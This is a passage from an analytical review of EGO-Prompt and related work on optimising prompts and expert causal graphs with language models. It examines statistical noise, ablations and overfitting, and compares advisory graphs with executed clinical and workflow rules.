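The total is 285 because the travel test set appears to contain 85 cases. Zhao and colleagues report using 100 cases for each task, which would give accuracies with at most two decimal places, but every travel accuracy in their main comparison is a multiple of 1/85. For example, EGO-Prompt's accuracy with GPT-4o mini is 0.506 (43/85), and the original prompt's is 0.459 (39/85).

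Test sets of this size leave a lot to chance. The standard error of an accuracy of 0.40 on 100 cases is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100) ≈ 0.05

A system that is right 40% of the time in the long run would therefore score from about 0.30 to 0.50 on most such test sets. Testing two methods on the same cases removes some of this random variation from the comparison, but not all of it. On Covid, EGO-Prompt with GPT-4o mini got 41 cases right and TextGrad got 38. It could be that 12 cases were right only with EGO-Prompt and 9 only with TextGrad, and chance alone could easily produce that split.

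The variation between runs matters too, because the published scores are the best of three. If the reported 20% means that ten runs scoring around 0.40 spread over a range of 0.08, the best of three would beat the average by about 0.02. Reporting the best run for every method still favours the methods that vary most. A health department that can run the optimiser only once would want to know the average.

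Chance also affects which edits the program keeps. A run of 12 steps tests 24 candidates, and the program keeps each one only if it beats the best validation score so far. Suppose no candidate makes a real difference and all the scores vary independently around the same level. The first candidate has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of being the best of three, and so on up to 1 in 25. These chances add up to about 2.8, so the program would keep nearly three useless revisions per run on average. A validation set of 1,000 cases would reduce the standard error to about 0.015. At four cents per 100 forecasts, this would add only about 70 cents to each step, which seems well worth it.

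### What the expert's graph contributed

EGO-Prompt adds a graph, a second stage and an optimiser to the original prompt, so its score alone can't show how much the expert helped. Zhao and colleagues ran several reduced versions with GPT-4o mini. "Fixed" in this table means that the program used the text but never edited it, and the first column covers both the graph and the graph model's instructions:

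| Graph | Predictor's instructions | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed | 0.328 |
| None | Optimised | 0.345 |
| Fixed | Fixed | 0.362 |
| Fixed | Optimised | 0.334 |
| Optimised | Fixed | 0.343 |
| Optimised together with the instructions | Optimised | 0.363 |
| Optimised in turn with the instructions | Optimised | 0.410 |

Without any optimisation, adding the expert's graph raised mean F1 from 0.328 to 0.362 and the number of correct answers from 105 to 110. This is the most direct evidence that the graph is useful, though the second stage might have helped even without it. Once the program optimised the predictor's instructions, the version with a fixed graph scored 0.334, slightly less than the version with no graph.

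Optimising only the instructions or only the graph gave a lower test score than leaving both unchanged. Optimising both at once brought no improvement, and only alternating between them gave a clear gain. The program keeps a revision only if it raises the validation score, so the versions with one text optimised should have done at least as well on the validation cases as the version they started from. Either their revisions suited the validation cases better than the test cases, or these lower test scores are noise.

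If that gain is real, the best instructions must depend heavily on the graph. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of dependence in systems where one language model passes its response to another. They wrote ten prompts for each stage, tried all 100 combinations on 30 questions, and repeated this for three tasks with two language models. The best prompt for one stage hardly depended on the prompt for the other. Interactions between the two prompts accounted for at most 2.15% of the variation in scores and were never statistically significant. Their prompts contained no causal graphs, and they expect stronger dependence in some other systems, such as those where the second model relies on the format of the first one's output. Even so, their result is a reason to suspect that some of the rise from 0.363 to 0.410 was luck.

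In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues varied the graph that the optimiser started from. They reversed all the expert's arrows, removed some or all of them at random, or left the graph intact. Their table prints a "mean F1" for each version, but in every row except the first, this figure is actually the average of accuracy and F1. Here are the correct means, calculated from the F1 scores for each task:

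| Starting graph | Mean F1 | Printed mean | Correct answers out of 285 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph at any stage | 0.345 | 0.345 | 111 |
| All arrows reversed | 0.340 | 0.350 | 101 |
| Empty | 0.386 | 0.394 | 113 |
| One third of the arrows | 0.374 | 0.378 | 108 |
| Two thirds of the arrows | 0.398 | 0.402 | 114 |
| Complete | 0.410 | 0.421 | 122 |

These runs compare starting points, not finished graphs, because the program edited every graph afterwards and could partly repair a reversed one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a partly broken graph may be worse than no guidance, because starting with a third of the arrows gave a lower score than starting with none. But the program could still add arrows to the empty graph. The run that never had a graph scored 0.345, less than the 0.374 for the run that started with a third of the arrows. The crash graph has only three statements, so a third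 of it is one statement, and the result may depend on which one was kept.

The expert's share of the improvement depends on which score is used. Starting from an empty graph raised mean F1 by 0.041 over using no graph, and starting from the expert's draft added another 0.024, so most of the F1 improvement came without the expert. Measured by correct answers, most of the improvement came from the expert, since the empty start gained two and the expert's draft gained nine. The test sets are too small to settle how much the expert contributed.

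Reversing the arrows hurt performance most on the Covid task, where F1 fell to 0.303, compared with 0.359 without a graph. On crashes and travel, the reversed graphs still scored slightly better than no graph, possibly because a forecast needs only an association. In the crash graph, a reversed arrow would run from crash severity to the driver's blood alcohol. This is absurd as a causal claim, but the model can still learn from it that alcohol and severe crashes go together.

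Zhao and colleagues advise users who doubt their graph to start with an empty one and let the program build it. The results give some support for doing this to raise the score. But although the resulting graph looks just like an expert's, it contains only the program's guesses, so it would need at least as much review as an expert's graph.

### What the criticism teaches

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested textual gradients with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operations. They found no significant loss of accuracy when they replaced the correct training labels with wrong ones. If textual gradients worked like numerical ones, the wrong labels would have taught the system to give wrong answers. Except on the puzzles, the chain of criticisms was also mostly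 no better than a single request to rewrite the prompt. The results are more convincing for the versions that did not check each revision on validation cases, which had 30 runs each. The versions with this check, which EGO-Prompt also uses, had five runs each, so the tests had only a 12% chance of detecting even a large effect.

Melcer and colleagues think the criticism mainly teaches general habits, such as reasoning step by step or not giving up too early, and seldom passes on lessons specific to a question. A critic that reads about Vermont might therefore improve the prompt without adding anything about epidemics.

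A false instruction can improve accuracy by offsetting a model's bias. In some of the logic puzzles, the right answer is "unknown" because nobody can tell whether a certain character is lying. The model gave this answer far too often. In one run, a second language model that was judging the answers wrongly claimed that a puzzle had a definite solution, and criticism based on that claim led to a rule that these puzzles always have one. This false rule raised accuracy because "unknown" was rarely correct. When the criticism was based directly on the labels, as it is in EGO-Prompt, the prompts usually gained gentler and more accurate advice, which worked less well.

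A causal statement could raise the score in the same way. Suppose the predictor outputs "stable" too often. The false statement that any rise in cases fills the hospitals within days would push forecasts away from "stable" and might raise F1. If it did, the program would keep the statement in the graph.

Some of the benefit may come from trying many versions. On the logic puzzles, Melcer and colleagues found that choosing the best of five revisions at each step worked better than accepting every revision. They found no significant improvement from checking a single revision and rejecting it if the score fell. EGO-Prompt checks one revision of each kind per step, so it gets little of this benefit.

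Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tested a method in which a model proposes each prompt after reading a few random examples, and the program keeps the prompt with the best validation score, without any criticism of errors. On six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 mini, this matched the average accuracy of GEPA, an optimiser that has a model study its failures, and used 55% fewer calls. GEPA was still better on some tasks that needed more reasoning, by six percentage points on one set of questions that require facts from several documents. Zhao and colleagues' experiments include no such comparison. GPT-4o could propose 24 versions of the Covid graph from randomly chosen cases, without seeing any forecasts, and the program could keep the best. If that did as well as EGO-Prompt, it would suggest that the optimiser gained nothing useful from the errors.

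Zhang and colleagues also measured how often prompt optimisation works. They ran six methods, not including TextGrad, on four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. In 49% of the 72 runs, the optimised prompt scored lower than the original instructions. There was only one task on which all six methods improved the average score, and it required ratings in a structured format that Haiku could produce but didn't use by default.

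Better answer formatting probably explains some of EGO-Prompt's largest gains too. Before optimisation, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters got only 6% of the Covid cases right, well below guessing, and Zhao and colleagues report that it failed to produce structured answers. Afterwards, its mean F1 across the three tasks rose from 0.092 to 0.276. This improvement contributes to the 49.9% average gain they report for open models, but much of the improvement may have come from writing labels the scoring program could read.

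Zhang and colleagues suggest a small test of whether a task is worth optimising. The user generates 10 to 20 prompts, tries them on 20 questions and goes ahead if the best one gains more than two points. This worked on their four tasks, but it wouldn't suit the Covid forecasts, where each answer is either right or wrong. One more correct answer out of 20 adds five points, so the best of 20 equally good prompts would often pass by luck.

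### When more editing makes things worse

The choice of training cases also matters. In an example from *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), criticism of a wrong answer raised a prompt's accuracy from 74.1% to 88.9%. Criticism of a correct answer reduced accuracy to 38.5%, presumably because the critic found faults where there were none. EGO-Prompt draws each batch of three training cases at random, so at an accuracy of 40%, nearly four in five batches will contain at least one forecast that needed no correction.

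Criticising only mistakes can cause a different problem. As Xu and colleagues kept revising the prompt for difficult questions, it grew to over 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and by the twelfth step accuracy had fallen back to 73.2%. Rules written for hard cases had begun to cause errors on easy ones. Melcer and colleagues saw no such overfitting in 100 steps, so the risk evidently depends on the set-up. They didn't restrict the criticism to failures, and they used different tasks and a different model.

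To prevent this, Xu and colleagues check each revision against 20 questions that the original prompt answered correctly. A revision passes only if its improvement on hard questions exceeds its loss on these 20, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.1 with each step. If a revision fixes 40% of the hard questions but breaks 3 of the 20 others, the loss is 15%. At the start, the weighted loss is 1.5 × 15 = 22.5 points, so the revision passes. Twelve steps later it is 2.7 × 15 = 40.5 points, so the same revision fails. EGO-Prompt uses only the overall F1, so it could accept a graph that corrects ten forecasts and spoils eight good ones. Xu and colleagues also use the test set only once, at the end, whereas Zhao and colleagues' cost breakdown includes up to one test-set evaluation per step. These evaluations do no harm as long as nobody uses the scores to choose a version.

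A narrow rule may pass all these checks if the test cases resemble the training cases. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, illustrate the problem with counting questions. An instruction to list each item before counting applies to all of them, while an instruction to count tomatoes as vegetables helps with very few. They define a prompt's inefficiency as its length multiplied by the degree to which its rules are narrow:

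inefficiency = number of tokens × (1 − average scope)

Scope is 1 for a rule relevant to every case and close to 0 for one that rarely applies. A 300-token prompt with an average scope of 0.9 has an inefficiency of 30, while a 1,000-token prompt with an average scope of 0.4 has an inefficiency of 600. Nobody can measure scope exactly, so the system has a language model sort criticisms into general rules, patches for single cases and style comments, and keeps only the general rules. On tasks that differed from the training data, this improved accuracy by up to 11.8% over TextGrad.

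A causal graph should have an advantage here, since its format encourages general statements. But an optimiser could still write that "in small states, cases above 390 per 100,000 lead to a moderate rise in admissions", which does little more than describe Vermont. The Covid test examples come from the same pandemic as the training examples, so a good score on them wouldn't show whether such statements would hold in the next pandemic.

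Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for kinds of prompt edit that tend to help or hurt. They analysed 2,095 successive revisions from one optimiser and checked the patterns against 17,708 more from TextGrad and GEPA. Revisions that added reminders such as "make sure to" were associated with a drop in accuracy of about ten percentage points on mathematics problems. Requests to be brief or simple were associated with a drop of about eight points on logic problems, and prompts that encouraged a model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with a gain of about six points on multi-step tasks.

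Gong and Wen stress that these are associations, not causal effects. An optimiser tends to add reminders after a prompt has failed, much as doctors give more medicine to sicker patients. They adjusted for the length of the earlier prompt and other measured differences, but not for everything the optimiser had seen. The mathematics result also comes mostly from one set of problems, which showed a fall of 28 points, compared with only 2 on the other. Because optimisers often change several things at once, a record of revisions can't isolate the effect of any one change. To isolate the effect of a new arrow in the Covid graph, someone could delete only that arrow and compare the scores with and without it on a large set of new cases.

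## Working out what an edit says about the expert

EGO-Prompt returns the experts' graph with some relations removed and others added. It keeps edits because they raise a forecasting score, and a score can rise for reasons unrelated to the expert. Experts could still easily read the changes as a list of their mistakes. Zhao and colleagues write that the edits correct "biases or flaws" in the expert's graph, and in a conference poster they promise "knowledge correction and discovery".

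An expert bias is a systematic error that pushes many of an expert's judgements in the same direction. For example, a hospital doctor who sees only patients ill enough to be admitted might overestimate the danger of Covid throughout a graph. A single arrow pointing the wrong way is a mistake rather than a bias, and an expert may deliberately leave out a weak relation to keep the graph short. Finding a bias requires looking for a pattern across many judgements. Suppose a review finds four mistakes in an expert's graphs, and all four exaggerate the effects of government restrictions. This may reflect a bias, but if each mistake were equally likely to exaggerate or understate the effects, all four would still go the same way one time in eight.

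Even a single edit is hard to interpret. Suppose the program deletes the arrow from reported cases to restriction policy, and the score rises. There are at least four possible reasons:

- The expert was wrong, and governments paid no attention to case numbers.
- The relation is true but doesn't help with this forecast. The description of Vermont already lists the restrictions in force, so the model has no need to infer them from cases.
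- The wording didn't suit this model. GPT-4o mini might have taken "can trigger policy tightening" as a reason to expect fewer admissions next week, although restrictions take longer than that to work.
- The deletion made no real difference, and the score rose by luck.

The expert made a mistake only if governments really ignored case numbers. Added arrows raise the same doubts, and the expert may also have known about the relation but left it out because it seemed too weak or too obvious.

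### What the program changed in the three graphs

The program did delete that arrow. Zhao and colleagues print the edited Covid graph with the changes marked, and it differs from the original in these relations:

| Relation | Change |
|---|---|
| Demographics → restriction policy | Deleted |
| Reported cases → restriction policy | Deleted |
| Population immunity → hospitalisations | Explanation deleted, and probably the arrow too |
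| Healthcare system → hospitalisations | Added |

The paper's discussion gives the demographics deletion and the healthcare addition as examples, and describes the deleted relations as "weak or incorrect". The other two changes appear only in the marked-up wording. The explanation about reported cases now ends at hospital admissions and no longer includes the clause about tighter policy. The new explanation about immunity mentions only new infections, while the old one also covered severe cases that need hospital care.

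Both relations are credible. Governments watched case numbers closely during the pandemic, and immunity can keep infected people from becoming seriously ill. Without an arrow from immunity to hospitalisations, the graph implies that immunity reduces admissions only by preventing infections. A hospital planner who believed this would expect the same number of infections to fill as many beds in a highly immune state as in one with little immunity.

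A simple explanation for deleting the arrows from reported cases and demographics is that a model given the current restrictions doesn't need information about what led to them. But this explanation also applies to the arrows to restriction policy from intensive care conditions and hospitalisations, and the program kept both, so some of the choice may have been luck.

The demographics arrow could also have been right for a reason the expert didn't write down. The explanation was about age and vulnerability, but Vermont's demographic entry records how the state voted, and party politics influenced Covid restrictions in many US states. An epidemiologist might have corrected the explanation and kept the arrow.

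The healthcare arrow is the best candidate for something the expert overlooked. The program's explanation, that poor prevention and treatment lead to more hospitalisations, is plausible. But the expert had already connected healthcare to hospitalisations indirectly, through vaccination and immunity, and may have thought that was enough. Better access to care could also increase hospitalisations, because more sick people could get a hospital bed. It is unclear why the arrow would help with this forecast, since Vermont's healthcare entry describes the pandemic as a whole and can't explain why admissions rise one week and fall the next.

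The crash graph grew from three statements to nine. The new ones cover road conditions, safety equipment, the type of road, light and weather, traffic controls, and the vehicle. One is that seat belts reduce injuries. Every crash specialist knows this, so its absence from the original graph is a sign that the first draft was short rather than that the expert was biased. The explanation for traffic controls is that they reduce the risk of a collision. This is of little use for predicting how severe a collision will be, since every case in the data is already a collision.

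The added statements can also suggest opposite outcomes. In the fatal crash that Zhao and colleagues print as an example, a driver was overtaking on the wrong side of an undivided road. The new statements about undivided roads and older vehicles suggest a severe crash, but those about seat belts, daylight and clear weather suggest a mild one, because both drivers wore belts and it was a clear afternoon.

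The program also reworded all three of the expert's original crash statements. Two of them now show the severity levels in capitals and angle brackets, much like the format the model must use for its answer. The claim that alcohol makes fatal crashes more likely is otherwise almost unchanged. If this edit raised the score, it probably helped the model connect the statement to a label, so the higher score would not be evidence about what the expert believed.

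Judging by the new numbering, the program deleted four of the ten statements in the Swiss travel graph. One was that business travellers prefer faster transport. The statement about travel time already covers this, so the program may have removed a repetition. Another was that people with heavy luggage may prefer the train or the car. The graph still has arrows from age and trip purpose to luggage, even though luggage no longer affects anything, so the program doesn't reliably remove what doesn't help the forecast.

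### Right answers from many different graphs

Even if every edit raises the score and none of the gains are due to chance, the arrows can still be wrong. *EvoCause* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using a system that diagnoses faults in telecommunication networks. One failure can set off a cascade of alarms, and engineers need to find the root causes, the alarms that started it. In the system's graph, each node is a type of alarm, and an arrow means that one alarm can trigger another. For each incident, a program takes only the alarms that occurred and returns as root causes those with no arrow from any of the others.

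Here an algorithm draws the first graph from past alarms, and the experts label the root causes of past incidents. A language model, Qwen3-32B, sees 20 labelled incidents at a time, along with the program's diagnoses, and proposes arrows to add, remove or reverse. Ordinary code rejects edits that contain unknown alarms or create cycles. The system keeps the graph that gave exactly the right root causes for the most labelled incidents. It then diagnoses incidents from that graph alone, without the language model.

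In one incident that Zan and colleagues print, a port on a device failed, a link went down, and a session between devices ended 11 seconds later. The expert labelled the port alarm as the root cause. To give this answer, the graph must have no arrow to the port alarm and at least one arrow to each of the others. Three alarms allow 25 acyclic graphs, and five of them meet these conditions:

1. port → link and port → session
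2. port → link → session
3. port → link → session, with another arrow from port to session
4. port → session → link
5. port → session → link, with another arrow from port to link

All five graphs give the right answer, but they differ on whether the link failure ended the session, the lost session brought down the link, or neither affected the other. An edit that replaced one with another would not change this diagnosis.

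More incidents can narrow the choice of graph. If the link and session alarms occur without the port alarm, and the expert blames the link, only the two graphs with an arrow from link to session remain. Zan and colleagues show that consistent labels can only shrink the set of possible graphs. Only one graph is left if we already know which alarms are connected and each connected pair occurs on its own in some correctly labelled incident. They note that real incidents need not meet this condition.

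To measure how much the arrows improved, Zan and colleagues generated incidents from ten artificial networks with 50 alarm types each, where they knew the true graph. They started from graphs drawn by three algorithms, PC, NOTEARS and THPs, and also scored random graphs without editing them. These are the average F1 scores, out of 100:

| Starting graph | Root causes, before editing | Root causes, after | Arrows, before editing | Arrows, after |
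|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 52.0 | 63.6 | 64.8 | 69.4 |
| NOTEARS | 30.0 | 55.1 | 34.4 | 37.9 |
| THPs | 37.1 | 55.7 | 47.9 | 50.3 |
| Random | 47.2 | – | 5.7 | – |

Editing the NOTEARS graphs nearly doubled their score for root causes but raised their score for arrows by less than four points. The random graphs had hardly any correct arrows, yet they scored higher on root causes than the unedited graphs from NOTEARS and THPs. They did, however, get every root cause right in slightly fewer incidents than NOTEARS (6.1% against 7.4%). The arrows improved a little from every starting graph, so the labels do contain some information about them. But someone who saw only the better diagnoses would greatly overestimate how much of the graph editing had corrected.

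Zan and colleagues also used 10,922 real incidents from a network in Jakarta. The unedited graphs from PC, NOTEARS and THPs scored 65.2, 70.7 and 76.6 on root causes, and after editing all three scored about 92.5. They conclude that editing makes the system less dependent on its starting graph. This is true of its diagnoses, but they don't report whether the three final graphs have the same arrows, and nobody has a true graph of this network to compare them with. The network has 194 alarm types, so a graph could connect 18,721 pairs, and many different graphs could give similar answers.

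The arrows that all three final graphs share would be easy to count and the most promising ones to show an engineer. However, the same language model proposed the edits each time, so the shared arrows could come from what it had already learned about alarms. Zan and colleagues tested how much the model relied on the alarms' names by replacing titles such as "Link Down" with meaningless codes. When editing started from the PC graph, the score for root causes fell from 92.6 to 86.5, so editing without names still achieved 21 of the 27 points gained with them.

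GPT-4o, which edits the Covid graph, surely also learned about healthcare and hospitals in training. A researcher could check whether this influences its edits by giving it the expert's graph without any cases or forecasts and asking which arrows are missing. If it suggested the arrow from healthcare to hospitalisations, the program might have added that arrow without learning anything from its wrong forecasts.

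The experts' labels can also be biased. Zan and colleagues point out that if 5% of the labels are wrong, the share of incidents that any given graph gets right changes by at most five percentage points. Scattered errors don't favour any particular arrow. But if the engineers always blamed the link when the port was at fault, a graph with the arrow from port to link reversed would match the label in many of those incidents. That would raise the graph's score, so the system might select it and build the experts' bias into the graph.

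### How often a useless edit looks like an improvement

EGO-Prompt tests each edit on only 100 validation cases, so luck has a large effect on which edits it keeps. Suppose an edit is worthless, but the new wording still changes ten forecasts from right to wrong or from wrong to right, with an equal chance of each. The number of correct forecasts rises if at least six of the ten changes are for the better:

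P(6 or more out of 10) = (210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.38

A worthless edit would therefore show a gain in accuracy about 38% of the time. The program uses F1 rather than accuracy, but the result should be similar.

More validation cases wouldn't solve this on their own. If the edit changed 100 forecasts out of 1,000, exact ties would be rarer, so the chance of a gain would rise to 46%. But lucky gains would be smaller, typically about one percentage point with 1,000 cases compared with three with 100. A program with a large validation set should therefore require a minimum gain instead of accepting any increase.

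If nine or more of the ten changed forecasts improved, the evidence would be stronger, because this would happen by luck only 1% of the time. But a run can test 12 revisions of the graph. If all 12 were worthless and each changed ten forecasts, there would be a 12% chance that at least one did this well.

Testing the same edit again on new cases is more effective. If a worthless edit changes ten forecasts in each separate test, it has a 14% chance of showing a gain in two tests out of two and a 5% chance in three out of three.

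### Gathering better evidence

The four explanations of an edit lead to different predictions, which a health department could test:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The expert was wrong | Several models benefit from the edit, and data about epidemics support it |
| The relation is true but not useful | Forecasts are as good without it, but data about epidemics support the relation |
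| The wording suits one model | The gain disappears when someone rephrases the statement or uses another model |
| Luck | The gain disappears on new cases |

The department could begin by repeating the whole process. Zhao and colleagues print one edited graph for each task, so we don't know how often another run would make the same changes. Twenty runs with different random seeds, which change the training cases the program draws, would cost at most $100 at their prices. If 17 runs added the healthcare arrow and only 3 deleted the arrow from cases to policy, the healthcare arrow would deserve more attention. Some runs should use other models to make the forecasts, and some should use another model to write the edits. GPT-4o wrote all the published edits, and an arrow might keep appearing because of that model's existing bias.

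The next step is to undo the edits one at a time. The four changes to the Covid graph can be combined in 16 ways, and forecasting 1,000 cases with each combination would cost about $6.40 with GPT-4o mini. Testing every combination would also reveal edits that help only when another one is present. The department could then rephrase each useful statement in several ways to see whether the gain depends on its wording.

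A run needs fewer than 240 of the 5,200 Covid records, so plenty of new cases are available. Setting aside whole states or a later period would be best, since two Vermont records from neighbouring weeks share most of their text.

All these tests use forecasts, so none of them can distinguish a false relation from a true one that doesn't help the model. That requires evidence about the epidemic itself. In *CauScientist* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes edits to a causal graph, and a program accepts only those that improve the graph's fit to a set of measurements. The score for fit includes a penalty for complexity, because extra arrows nearly always improve the fit. To check whether the score reflects a graph's accuracy, Peng and colleagues made 100 damaged versions of a known graph with 37 factors. Versions with more errors tended to score worse, with a correlation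 of 0.85. Zhao and colleagues report no such check for the forecasting score.

A graph can fit the data better and still mislead. Peng and colleagues combined their method with an algorithm called FCI on the same 37-factor network. With the larger of their two language models, the final graphs averaged 31.2 missing, extra or reversed arrows, compared with 30.0 for FCI alone, although FCI alone found fewer of the true arrows. Their data included experiments in which someone had set the value of a factor, which a health department would rarely have. Without such experiments, two graphs with opposite arrows can fit the data equally well. If vaccination and immunity rise together, for example, the figures alone can't show which one causes the other.

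Experts can help with such cases if they don't know which version came from the program. The department could show epidemiologists pairs of statements, one from the original graph and one from the edited graph, in random order. If 12 epidemiologists had no real preference, ten or more would choose the program's version only 2% of the time. The epidemiologists should say separately whether the relation exists and whether it would help forecast next week's admissions. The expert who drew the graph should explain any missing arrow before learning that the program added it, because it is hard to recall a reason fairly after seeing the correction. Blinding can't remove a bias that the whole field shares, so the experts' agreement doesn't replace the data.

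The department could measure how strongly a deletion suggests that an arrow is false by adding some arrows it knows to be false. Suppose that, over many runs, the program deletes 60% of these but also 30% of the true arrows. A deletion then doubles the odds that an arrow is false. If one in ten of the expert's own arrows is false, a deletion raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:9 and the probability from 10% to 18%, so the expert would still probably be right. Zhao and colleagues came close to running this experiment when they reversed every arrow in the starting graphs, but they report only how well the system forecast afterwards, not how many arrows the program turned back.

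Once the department knows which edits correct real mistakes, it can look for a bias. If most of the corrections to an expert's graphs weaken the effect of restrictions, and the same happens in graphs about influenza and measles, the expert probably overestimates that effect. The department can't establish this from four changes to one graph.

### Using an expert who may be wrong

A department can also use an expert's knowledge while limiting the damage from mistakes. *From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) uses the expert's graph only to order a program's statistical tests. The method starts from the PC algorithm, which first connects every pair of factors and then removes a connection if a test finds the two independent after accounting for some of their neighbours.

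With limited data, these tests make mistakes, so their order affects the result. Every false connection gives a factor an extra neighbour, which leads to extra tests that could wrongly remove a true connection. The program therefore starts with the connections that the expert thinks are false. In the Covid graph, for example, it would test the link between vaccination and reported cases early, because the expert drew no arrow between them. The connection would still stay if none of the tests showed the two to be independent.

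Because the expert can't overrule a test, the program will find the right graph given enough data, even if the expert is wrong about everything. This guarantee depends on the usual statistical assumptions, including that the data contain every common cause. For limited data, Hiremath and colleagues prove a weaker result about gPC-Guess, a version they redesigned to make more use of the expert. If the expert is right about each pair at least half the time, gPC-Guess is on average at least as likely to find exactly the right connections as it would be with a random order. Its chances improve as the expert becomes more accurate.

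One test of gPC-Guess used 100 samples of data on 11 proteins and related molecules in cells. Its F1 for finding connections rose by over 30 percentage points as simulated experts became more accurate. With guesses from Claude Opus 4.1, performance improved by 15%, and gPC-Guess beat the methods without expert guidance by roughly ten points. In other tests, simulated experts who were wrong more often than right lowered F1 by about 8%.

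The Claude result may partly reflect memorization, because the protein data are a well-known benchmark. In *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*, Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem by giving a language model the name of a dataset and the title of its paper, then asking it to list the variables. Based on the results, they treated the protein data as possibly contaminated and reported them separately. Their system also uses a language model as the expert, but here the model's answers affect the outcome. The system keeps the arrows that the model and a statistical algorithm agree on, and decides the disputed ones by combining the fit to the data with how consistently the model supports each arrow.

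The guarantee for limited data also assumes that the expert's errors are independent of each other. A biased expert violates this assumption by making related errors, such as connecting restriction policy to nearly everything. Hiremath and colleagues' guarantee for large amounts of data doesn't need this assumption, so a bias could make the program less accurate for a while, but not permanently. EGO-Prompt has no similar protection, because it puts the expert's statements directly into the graph model's prompt. Even with more data about epidemics, EGO-Prompt would remove a false statement only if deleting it improved the forecasts.

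A department with numerical records for each state could run gPC-Guess on those records to check the expert's connections, then give the graph to the language model. The expert would still need to write the explanations, because a statistical test can support a connection between immunity and admissions but can't show how immunity keeps people out of hospital.

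## Making the graph determine the answer

EGO-Prompt's graph is advisory, because the predictor reads the case itself and chooses the label. The predictor can therefore keep using a relation after an expert deletes its arrow from the graph. In a stricter design, a program executes the graph, following it from the facts of the case to the answer. The language model does only limited jobs, such as finding a number in a report or judging whether one condition holds.

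Designs in which the graph determines the answer differ in how much they leave to the language model. The alarm graph of Zan and colleagues diagnoses network faults without using a language model, while in the least strict designs the model writes the graph and decides close cases.

Much of the evidence comes from clinical guidelines, whose graphs are not causal. An arrow in a guideline graph means "if this condition holds, go here next", and each path ends in a category or an instruction, such as referral to a specialist. A program can follow such a graph without changes. The Covid graph needs more work before a program can follow it, because its arrows don't show how large each effect is.

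### One condition at a time

*Radiology Guideline-Derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support* (Zhou and Chen, 2026) turns guidelines on kidney cysts, masses near the ovaries and thyroid nodules into executable graphs. A language model, GPT-6-Luna, read each guideline section by section, collected its definitions, wrote rules and merged them into one graph. Each condition is a single fact, such as a diameter below 10 cm, and the rules join conditions with "and", "or", "not" and "at least". The medical content comes from the guidelines, but the model wrote the graphs.

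The input for a new case is a written description of the imaging findings. The program starts at the entry point and puts the conditions there to a second model, Jev, which picks from fixed options and writes no text. If a rule requires a certain imaging pattern and a diameter below 10 cm, the program takes that branch only when Jev answers yes to both. It continues until it reaches a risk category or a recommendation, and it logs every question and answer. These are the results on 347 cases:

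| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o reasoning step by step, without the guideline | 51.9% |
| Jev, without the guideline | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o reasoning over retrieved guideline passages | 80.1% |
| GPT-4o answering the graph's questions | 82.7% |
| Jev answering the graph's questions | 90.8% |

Jev's rise from 57.3% to 90.8% overstates the benefit of executing the graph, because without the graph Jev had only the case and short definitions of the possible answers. The two middle rows are a fairer comparison, since GPT-4o had the guideline's content in both. Executing the graph raised its score by nine cases out of 347. Some of the reference answers came from applying the guideline to the reported findings, so the scores partly measure agreement with the guideline rather than good medical judgment.

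Zhou and Chen checked the graphs against their sources and found support for 489 of 490 conditions and 266 of 276 rules. This check would not reveal a rule that GPT-6-Luna had left out.

### The same rules in a prompt and in a program

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared advisory and executed rules more directly in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*. Their system, MedDEx, plans treatment for lung cancer. The model does more than Jev, since it reads the whole patient record, fills in a structured form and later writes the treatment plan. After the form is filled in and before the plan is written, a program works out the cancer's stage and checks nine treatment scenarios in a fixed order. For metastatic cancer, which has spread to distant parts of the body, the program first checks for a mutation that drugs can target, then whether the cancer has grown after earlier treatment. Two coding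 assistants, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, drafted the rules from published guidelines, and the researchers reviewed them.

In one experiment, the program and a language model received the same completed forms and the same cancer stages. The table shows how often each chose the scenario that matched the clinician's own plan:

| Who chose the scenario | All patients | Metastatic cancer |
|---|---|---|
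| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 4.9% |
| Model with the rules in its prompt | 59.5% | 49.1% |
| The same, reasoning step by step | 58.3% | 52.1% |
| Program executing the rules | 79.9% | 86.8% |

Putting the rules in the prompt helped a good deal, and executing them in a program helped about as much again. The program applies its rules perfectly, but it agreed with clinicians in 79.9% of cases. In the rest, the form may have been wrong, the clinician may have departed from the guideline, or the keyword search may have failed to extract the right scenario from the clinician's plan.

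The models in these experiments had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably follow written rules better. The effect on the finished treatment plans was also smaller. When the model rather than the program chose the scenario, agreement with the clinicians' plans fell by 4.7 points out of 100. On a set of 7,747 multiple-choice questions, where the guideline often left several options open, MedDEx beat the best alternative by less than half a point. However, it needed only 2 model calls per question, compared with about 21 for a team of simulated specialists.

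Business procedures show a similar pattern. In *STAGE*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a program that followed a fixed graph of tasks with a version that let the model choose the next task. When the model chose, the share of bank dispute cases that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed correctly in all three attempts fell from 90% to 34%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it fell from 96% to 84%. However, the model could jump to any task, including ones the graph did not allow next, so the drop might have been smaller if it could choose only among permitted tasks.

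Giving a model a graph may not help at all. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a model that received a workflow graph but no outside program to track its progress did no better than a model without the graph in any of the domains tested.

### A causal graph for each question

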